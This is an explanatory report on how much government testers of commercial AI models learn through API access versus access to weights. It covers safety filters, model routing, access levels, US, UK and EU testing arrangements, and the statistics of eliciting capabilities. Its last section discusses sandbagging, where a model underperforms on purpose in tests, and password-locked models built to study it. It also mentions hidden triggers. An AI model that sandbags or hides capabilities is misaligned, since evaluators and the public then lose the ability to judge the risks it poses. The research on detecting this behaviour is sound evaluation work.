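# API-only and weight-level access in government evaluation of commercial AI models

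## What an API shows of a model and what its weights add

Governments use AI models that private companies build and own, and test them for dangerous abilities, reliability and the strength of their safeguards. Government testers normally reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their inputs to the model on someone else's computers and returns the outputs. The testers do not receive the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company and change it, so companies guard them closely.

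Evaluators and companies disagree about how much testing through an API can reveal. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about money and secrets, but much of it arises because "access to the model" can mean a customer's account, a private interface with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the weights.

### The path of a query

When a tester asks a commercial service to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server, the service typically passes the request through a gateway and an input filter, adds standing instructions, possibly selects which model will answer, runs the model, filters its output and logs the exchange. The order of these steps can differ between companies.

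The gateway checks which account sent a request and which model the request names. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page for developers, a model name can be an alias, and the model it points to depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the account. OpenAI also reduces refusals on its GPT-6.2 Astra model only for accounts with a separate approval, and only when the account turns the option on for the request. So two testers can send the same prompt to the same model name and get different behaviour. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may also run extra checks on everything it sends to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The account of a government team testing for hacking ability is among the most likely to trigger these checks.

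The request then goes through the input filter, usually a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise certain kinds of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on the model's outputs, and for frontier AI development. If the exploit request triggers one of these, it may never reach the model. In that case, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the API caller gets a normal response with no content, marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a category such as "cyber".

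When a request gets through, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the service's operator places before the user's text. These instructions can change the model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic found that the new model did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of this by editing the system prompt of its claude.ai app and left a fix in training for later models. Someone who queried the same weights without that prompt could still encounter the problem.

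The service may also send the request to a different model. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a Fable 5 classifier goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. API callers can opt in to the same arrangement, and the response then names the model that answered. After a switch, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, and those replies lack the marker that showed the first switch. A tester who doesn't check the model name or the usage record could mistake them for Fable 5's replies.

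Then the chosen model computes its answer (inference), an output filter can cut the answer off partway, and the company records the exchange.

When a model does not produce a requested exploit, a tester with only API access cannot tell why. The cause might be a filter, the system prompt, a switch to another model, a refusal trained into the weights, or a lack of ability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) likewise objects that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

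Anthropic's own results show how large the effect can be. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills like exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 score is the right number for an agency that wants to know what the public can do with the service, but it is badly misleading for one that worries about what a thief could do with the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, again describes one model in two configurations.

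The service in that example disclosed the switch, but nothing about an API forces a provider to do so. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, described a hidden safeguard against requests to help build rival frontier models. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction) and attaching a small trained add-on to the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). API callers now get a reason when the safeguard is triggered, but Anthropic made that change by choice, and users had learned of the safeguard from the system card rather than from their own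 queries.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

The last layer produces a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every possible next token i. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

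pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm of pᵢ is the token's log-probability. The service draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A user who sees only the text doesn't see the probabilities, and so can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, a tester who asks fifty times and reads only the text has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98 to the fiftieth power). A tester with log-probabilities can get the 2% figure from the first reply.

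Gradients are numbers that say how a small change in each weight, or in the input, would change a chosen output. Training runs on them. The developer picks a loss L, a formula that scores the model's errors, and repeatedly moves each weight w a small step against its gradient:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, or to a small add-on. Gradients with respect to the input are useful to attackers and testers alike, since they show which change of wording would most raise the chance of a forbidden answer. Answering an ordinary query does not require gradients at all, so a service has none lying around to disclose. Somebody has to run an extra computation on the weights to get them.

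The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before an answer, is text and therefore an output, although vendors may hide or summarise it. Anthropic blocks requests that ask Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, and directs callers to a separate, structured form of that reasoning.

### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues defined the terms that most later writers use. With **black-box access**, the evaluator designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs. **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as next-token probabilities. **White-box access** is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. **De facto white-box access** lets the evaluator run any procedure on the model indirectly, but not copy the weights. The last two can be grouped as weight-level access. Casper and colleagues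 also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results.

They match these kinds of access to a list of testing techniques. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only queries. Attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, interpretability (the study of what a model's internal numbers represent) and fine-tuning need at least de facto white-box access. Copying the weights is the only entry that requires full white-box access. If they are right, an evaluator who cannot take a copy loses no testing technique. However, this conclusion rests on a classification, not an experiment, and assumes an interface that will run anything the evaluator asks for.

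Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) build on this scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine the three into access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, chain of thought, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and how well the filters perform, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
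| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool and inference settings, detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

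Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though they grant that the code can be read in other ways. Even the lowest level includes two things ordinary customers don't get, a helpful-only model (a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests) and a way to turn off the filters. "API-only" access therefore ranges from an ordinary customer account to a privileged interface that removes most of the layers between the tester and the weights.

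### Possession, operation and information

Possession, operation and information are easier to tell apart than degrees of grey-box access. *Possession* means holding a copy of the weights. The holder can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without the company seeing their queries. *Operation* means being able to have computations run on the weights, such as answering a prompt, returning activations or taking a training step. *Information* means knowing things about the weights, such as what went into training, how the company tested the result and which version is in service.

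Possessing a model's weights, being able to operate the model, and having information about its training are separate kinds of access, and each can exist without the others. A person with a copy of the weights may not know what data produced them, and a regulator can read every training document without prompting the model. One kind of access also doesn't readily replace another. Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would remain very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who had the full training dataset. Operation without possession matters most for governments, because it might give testers what they need while the weights stay where they are. Testers could work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises.

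The literature often doesn't separate the three. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include training data in white-box access, which combines information with the other two. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, goes further and defines grey-box access as having a deployment's logs, system prompts and settings without the weights. Under that definition, a government department that builds a service on a vendor's model would count as a grey-box investigator even if it had never seen a log-probability. Casper and colleagues would call the same department a black-box user with some documents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mostly avoid the labels and use levels of access instead: outputs only, then logits or log-probabilities, then the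 activations of each hidden layer from last to first. These levels work well for reading a model's internal state but don't cover changing it.

Fine-tuning is the hardest kind of access to classify. Casper and colleagues place it at de facto white-box and above, while Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call it light grey. Charnock and colleagues count training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and training with the evaluator's own loss as white-box. This split makes sense, because a company can train a model on a customer's data through an API, using its own procedure, without showing the customer what changed inside the model. From here on, fine-tuning on supplied data through a company's interface counts as grey-box, and freely designed training counts as weight-level.

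How to classify helpful-only models is a smaller source of confusion. Charnock and colleagues list them under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put versions with few safeguards in a separate category. Querying a helpful-only model is still black-box access, because the evaluator is testing a different version rather than seeing further into the same one. Reports of such tests need to name the version as well as the type of access, because the access label means little on its own.

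The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the access required varies with the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to examine an application for unlawful discrimination. NTIA also cited a comment from ARC, an AI evaluation group, that auditors assessing the damage malicious use could do need to simulate the position of someone who has stolen the weights. The table below applies the same approach to questions a government might ask. Its entries still need to be tested against the evidence, and several may turn out too strict or too lax.

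| Question | Least access it seems to need | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| How does the service treat an ordinary user? | Black-box, with an ordinary account and every filter on | Operation |
| What is the most the model can do on a dangerous task? | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, filters off and the chain of thought | Operation |
| How often does a rare bad answer occur? | Black-box with very many queries, or grey-box with log-probabilities | Operation |
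| How well do the filters work on their own? | Grey-box, with the filters' responses | Operation |
| Can further training strip out the safety training? | Grey-box fine-tuning; weight-level access for the strongest attempts | Operation |
| Does the model underperform on purpose, or register that it is under test? | De facto white-box, with activations | Operation |
| Does the model contain a hidden trigger? | De facto white-box, with activations and gradients | Operation |
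| What could a thief do with the weights? | De facto white-box | Operation |
| Does the service run the same model that evaluators tested? | Grey-box, or a signed record of the weights that the hardware loaded | Operation or information |
| What did the company train the model on? | Documents and training data | Information |
| Can an agency use the model without the company seeing its queries? | Hosting outside the company's view, perhaps with a copy of the weights | Possession, perhaps |

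## What government evaluators are given now

Governments get most of their access to commercial models because the developers agree to it. The public terms of the main arrangements do not show that any government tester has weight-level access to a closed model. Much of the American record is secret, though, so gaps in it are only weak evidence about what happens in practice.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Basis | Access in the public terms | Weight-level access |
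|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | A Commerce Department centre, with staff from other agencies | Consent | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards or none | Not shown |
| Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Consent | "Access" for up to 30 days | Not shown; the detailed framework is secret |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's staff | Consent | Models with fewer safeguards, some information about the safeguards | Not shown |
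| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Legal power backed by fines | APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | Possible under the wording, which does not name weights |

### Testing agreements in the United States

The main civilian tester in the US is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works through voluntary agreements with developers.

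Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements with NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

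This is more than an ordinary customer gets. But "reduced or removed safeguards" could mean that a developer turned off the filters around a model and left its weights alone, in which case the model can still refuse, or that it supplied a helpful-only version, which has different weights. A low score on a hacking test is much stronger evidence of limited ability in the second case. Developers supply such versions frequently but not always, so an outsider can't tell which kind of model the testers had in any one of the 40 evaluations.

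The announcement does not mention weights, activations, gradients or fine-tuning. It is consistent with the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, but also with deeper access, since running a model in a classified environment does not determine whether testers can inspect its internals.

Evaluation reports would be the natural place to record these details, but the centre has stopped publishing them. Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre does still publish on methods. On 24 November it asked for public comment on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the president's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help.)

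The centre's position in government has also become less clear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre's formal position seems unchanged, as the November guidance still came out under NIST's name. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

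The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Deep access is expensive to use, and a team that can barely staff its query-based tests would not get much out of a model's activations.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which creates a second route to access. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and it puts the NSA in the lead rather than the Commerce Department. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

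Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government pick those partners together. Under the order's terms, these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

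A company can decline to take part in the programme, which is the second step, but it cannot decline the label. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made this point in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The NSA has to measure a model before it can call it covered, but the order's access provision applies to models already covered. A developer can ask the government for a ruling on a model still under development, and would presumably then let the NSA run the benchmark, though the order contains no terms for this. If a developer doesn't ask, the NSA could still test the model after release through an ordinary account. But the filters would still be in place, and the model could score far below what its weights are capable of, as Fable 5 did on exploit development.

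The order doesn't specify whether "access" means an API, a copy of the weights or something in between. It attaches conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, limits on use and nondisclosure. Any careful developer would want the insider-risk condition even if government staff had only an account, because an account on an unreleased model that is very good at hacking is also worth stealing. The condition therefore doesn't imply that staff might handle weights.

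Testers get at most 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing, and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which barely meets the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for black-box and grey-box testing. Even if a developer offered full access to a model's internals, the testers would have little time to use it.

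The programme is voluntary, but a company deciding whether to join knows that the government has other ways to press it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which probably contains the terms of access. They finished around 1 August. The White House then decided not to publish the framework and to show its details only to participating companies, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

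Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is helping to decide which companies can release models and which customers get them early, without legislation or outside oversight. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as revealing the framework only "very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories of records, including the framework and its legal basis.

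On 30 October the government refused to release any of what it had found in those categories. The refusal came despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The index of withheld records is the closest thing there is to a public description of the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by a small news site, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

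- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of the framework's legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release.

The government is withholding the partner lists under the exemption for confidential commercial information, because it drew the names from customer lists that companies had submitted. For the framework, it cites national security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and the privileges that protect internal deliberation and legal advice. It does not claim commercial confidentiality for the framework, so it has not cited vendors' trade secrets, a major concern in arguments about access to weights, as a reason to keep the access terms secret. Bot Mutiny found no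 court ruling on any of these grounds.

Seven pages is also rather short for a document that has to cover designation, access and partner selection. If the government receives weights or runs experiments on a model's internals, the detailed terms are probably in separate agreements with each company.

The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the access is good enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its errors. It proposes outside assessment by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. This would help with independence, but an outside assessor with the same limited account as the NSA would miss the same problems.

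Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to be exempt from the review, according to a Japanese trade-press column, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). The review therefore covers only models for which an agency has to negotiate access, although the agency could run any white-box test on open-weight models without asking permission.

### The Pentagon as a buyer

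Separately, Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up a cross-functional team to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework is due by June 2027. Section 1535 creates a steering committee to consider longer-term questions, including how the department should prepare for much more general AI.

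Both sections put duties on the department, not its suppliers. They don't entitle the assessment team to a vendor's weights, so its access to a commercial model depends on the contract. That may give the Pentagon more leverage than CAISI has, since a large customer can make access a condition of purchase. However, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency ordered to adopt a model quickly isn't in a good position to insist on access to its activations.

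### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart but no more legal power over developers. It relies on companies' permission to test unreleased models.

Companies have described some of what they share. OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the institute on biological misuse listed helpful-only versions of a model, prototype safeguards, and the internal policy guidance behind its safety monitor. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards for some tests and let the institute see the monitor's chain of thought. This access helps testers attack the safeguards, because they can find a weakness in one layer without first getting through the others. It is still black-box access to the model, plus information about the system around it, and the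 list did not include weights or activations.

The European Union is the exception because Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. The office can use this power only when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. It does not require every new model to go through government testing before release.

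How deep the access can go is open to argument. The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code does not include the weights, and a regulator could read all the code that runs a model and learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Still, "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough that the AI Office could plausibly ask a provider to return activations or carry out a fine-tuning run. A provider could answer that legislators who mentioned source code would also have mentioned weights if they had meant to include them. The wording better supports requests to have operations run on a model than requests to hand over its weights.

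The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about outside evaluators. For monitoring after release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of a model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both, where there is one. They can provide this through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. The listed access to these versions and their chains of thought is all black-box, even if the evaluator works on the developer's premises. Signatories can skip this step for models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed.

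### What pending proposals would compel

American states have mostly asked companies for information. California's SB 53 relies on companies to disclose how they manage risks and on government bodies to check their claims. A state can learn from these disclosures which tests a company ran, but not what a different test would have found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation.

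Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed an economic development bill on 24 July that would impose this requirement in section 164 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House version has no such provision. The two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill dies if they don't agree by 5 January. Anthropic and other large developers disagree about the requirement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

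The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment from the day before the vote, would require a large developer to hire an independent evaluator at least every 120 days and give it "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including the developer's most capable frontier models. That phrase isn't limited to released models, which matters because companies often use stronger models internally before release. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, such as banning the evaluator from copying or removing materials and requiring it to work on the developer's premises.

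The amendment doesn't mention weights. A developer could use the security rules to refuse to hand over a copy of them, but those rules would not obviously let it refuse to run a supervised experiment on them. The dispute would be over what counts as "reasonably necessary". An evaluator who believed that a model was underperforming on purpose could argue that checking this required access to activations, and the developer could reply that more queries would be enough. The state itself would get no access. The evaluators would be private, the developer could pay them, and the attorney general would set standards for their qualifications.

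Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal rules in November 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". They would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab might be able to study the weights without taking a copy, but working there doesn't guarantee that access. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. His objection is about who would benefit from the rules, so it would apply whether the evaluators had an API or the weights.

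The clearest demand for weights is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, such as the underlying code, training data and model weights. Those that did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Unlike the Massachusetts amendment, the bill would let a government take possession of the weights even if a particular test did not require a copy.

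## Measuring what a model can do

The most basic test of a model is whether it can carry out a dangerous task. The tester sets the task, the model attempts it, and the tester counts the successes, none of which obviously requires the weights. But a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and a tester who misses those reasons will report a dangerous model as safe. Testers therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. How much access a capability test needs depends largely on how much elicitation each kind of access allows.

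### From a task to an upper bound

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a typical evaluation in enough detail to follow each step. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The evaluator starts by choosing tasks. To measure hacking ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a copy of V8 with the flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Public tasks can leak into training data and inflate scores, so CAISI keeps some tasks private. One private set is PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's, but on PortBench CAISI measured it well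 below the older Opus 4.6.

The model also needs tools and a scaffold, the program that runs its commands, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. CAISI used a standard scaffold and allowed 300 messages per ExploitBench task. Choices like these affect the score. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. In mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer.

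Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the evaluator also has to decide how random to let it be and how many times to run it. Then comes scoring. ExploitBench has 16 flags, which run from reproducing a crash to executing any code the attacker likes, so a model that never finishes still gets credit for coming close. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

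p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

The last step, an inference, is the weakest part of the process. A score shows that the model can do at least that well, but an agency deciding whether a model is safe wants to know that it can't do much better. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. Treating a score as an upper bound assumes that nobody else will get much more out of the model with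 a better scaffold, more attempts or further training. Even the same institution's figures can change. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published about two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a higher score of 24% on ExploitBench without explaining the rise.

### Failures that a better interface can prevent

A grader that checks whether an exploit works scores a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Testing a helpful-only model mostly solves this problem. Without one, a tester can at least count the refusals. CAISI recorded how long each model kept working on ten ExploitBench tasks before it began to refuse or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably don't explain its low score there.

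Filters that run outside the model can cause the same error, as Fable 5's filters did in tests of exploit development. A company can switch them off for a tester's account, and CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through APIs with the filters disabled. However, it left every model's trained refusals in place, so the American models' scores may still somewhat understate their abilities.

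The effects of rate limits are harder to notice in the results, but a larger quota removes them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a cap on queries may leave a tester with too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result, and a rare success may never turn up.

Hidden reasoning can keep a tester from discovering that a score is too low, though it doesn't lower the score itself. Suppose a model identifies a flaw and then fails because the scaffold cut off a long file. The raw chain of thought would probably reveal this, and the tester could fix the scaffold and try again, but a vendor's two-line summary might leave it out.

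The tester also needs time for the repair. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. The testing agreement would have to allow more time, and a team with a copy of the weights would need that time just as much.

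A vendor can fix all five problems without giving testers access to the weights. But even a very good query interface can't rule out that the tester was unlucky or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

### How much repeated failure proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

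(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails a task n times and never succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

If a model succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, someone who runs it a thousand times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether this matters depends on how easily an attacker can recognise a success. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker can easily discard 997 failures.

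Governments rarely run close to a thousand attempts on demanding tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. If the 41 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

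The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, all ten attempts would fail 35% of the time, and the testers might then have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do it. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, so a thousand attempts could use up to 100 billion.

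The bound also applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget the tester used. More attempts under the same conditions tighten it but don't extend it to other conditions.

Log-probabilities can replace some of this sampling. Suppose the answer of interest is one exact string of 20 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.7 once the earlier ones are in place. The probability of the whole string is the product:

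0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

This is about one in 1,250. A tester who relied on sampling would need about 3,750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the string at least once. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text the tester supplies, the tester can calculate this probability from a single pass by adding up 20 numbers.

But 0.0008 is the probability of one exact wording. If 500 other wordings were also correct and each was just as likely, the model would answer correctly about 40% of the time. For an exploit, nobody can list all the programs that would work. Reasoning models add another complication, because the probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought c that comes before it:

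P(answer) = Σ P(c) · P(answer | c), summed over every possible c

The practical way to estimate that sum is to sample many chains of thought, which takes much of the computation that log-probabilities would otherwise save. Log-probabilities therefore help most with multiple-choice questions and other answers of fixed form, and least with long hacking tasks.

### Models that hide what they can do

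These estimates all assume that a model performs in the test as it would elsewhere. A sandbagging model underperforms in the test, so even a thousand failures are very weak evidence that it lacks a capability. A developer might have trained the model to do this, or the behaviour might have emerged from goals the model acquired in training. A model can sandbag without refusing anything, by giving plausible wrong answers.

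Researchers mostly study the problem by building models that sandbag. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

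It may seem odd that one example can do so much. For a question x with a correct answer y, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so reducing it makes the model more likely to write that answer, token by token. One worked answer can't teach a model to program. If the model then does far better on hundreds of other problems, most of the skill must have been in the weights already, and the training mainly changed whether the model uses it. Apparently the easiest way for training to make the correct answer more likely is to weaken the habit of imitating the weak model, and that change carries over to other problems. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so each example carries less information and the model can memorise it more easily.

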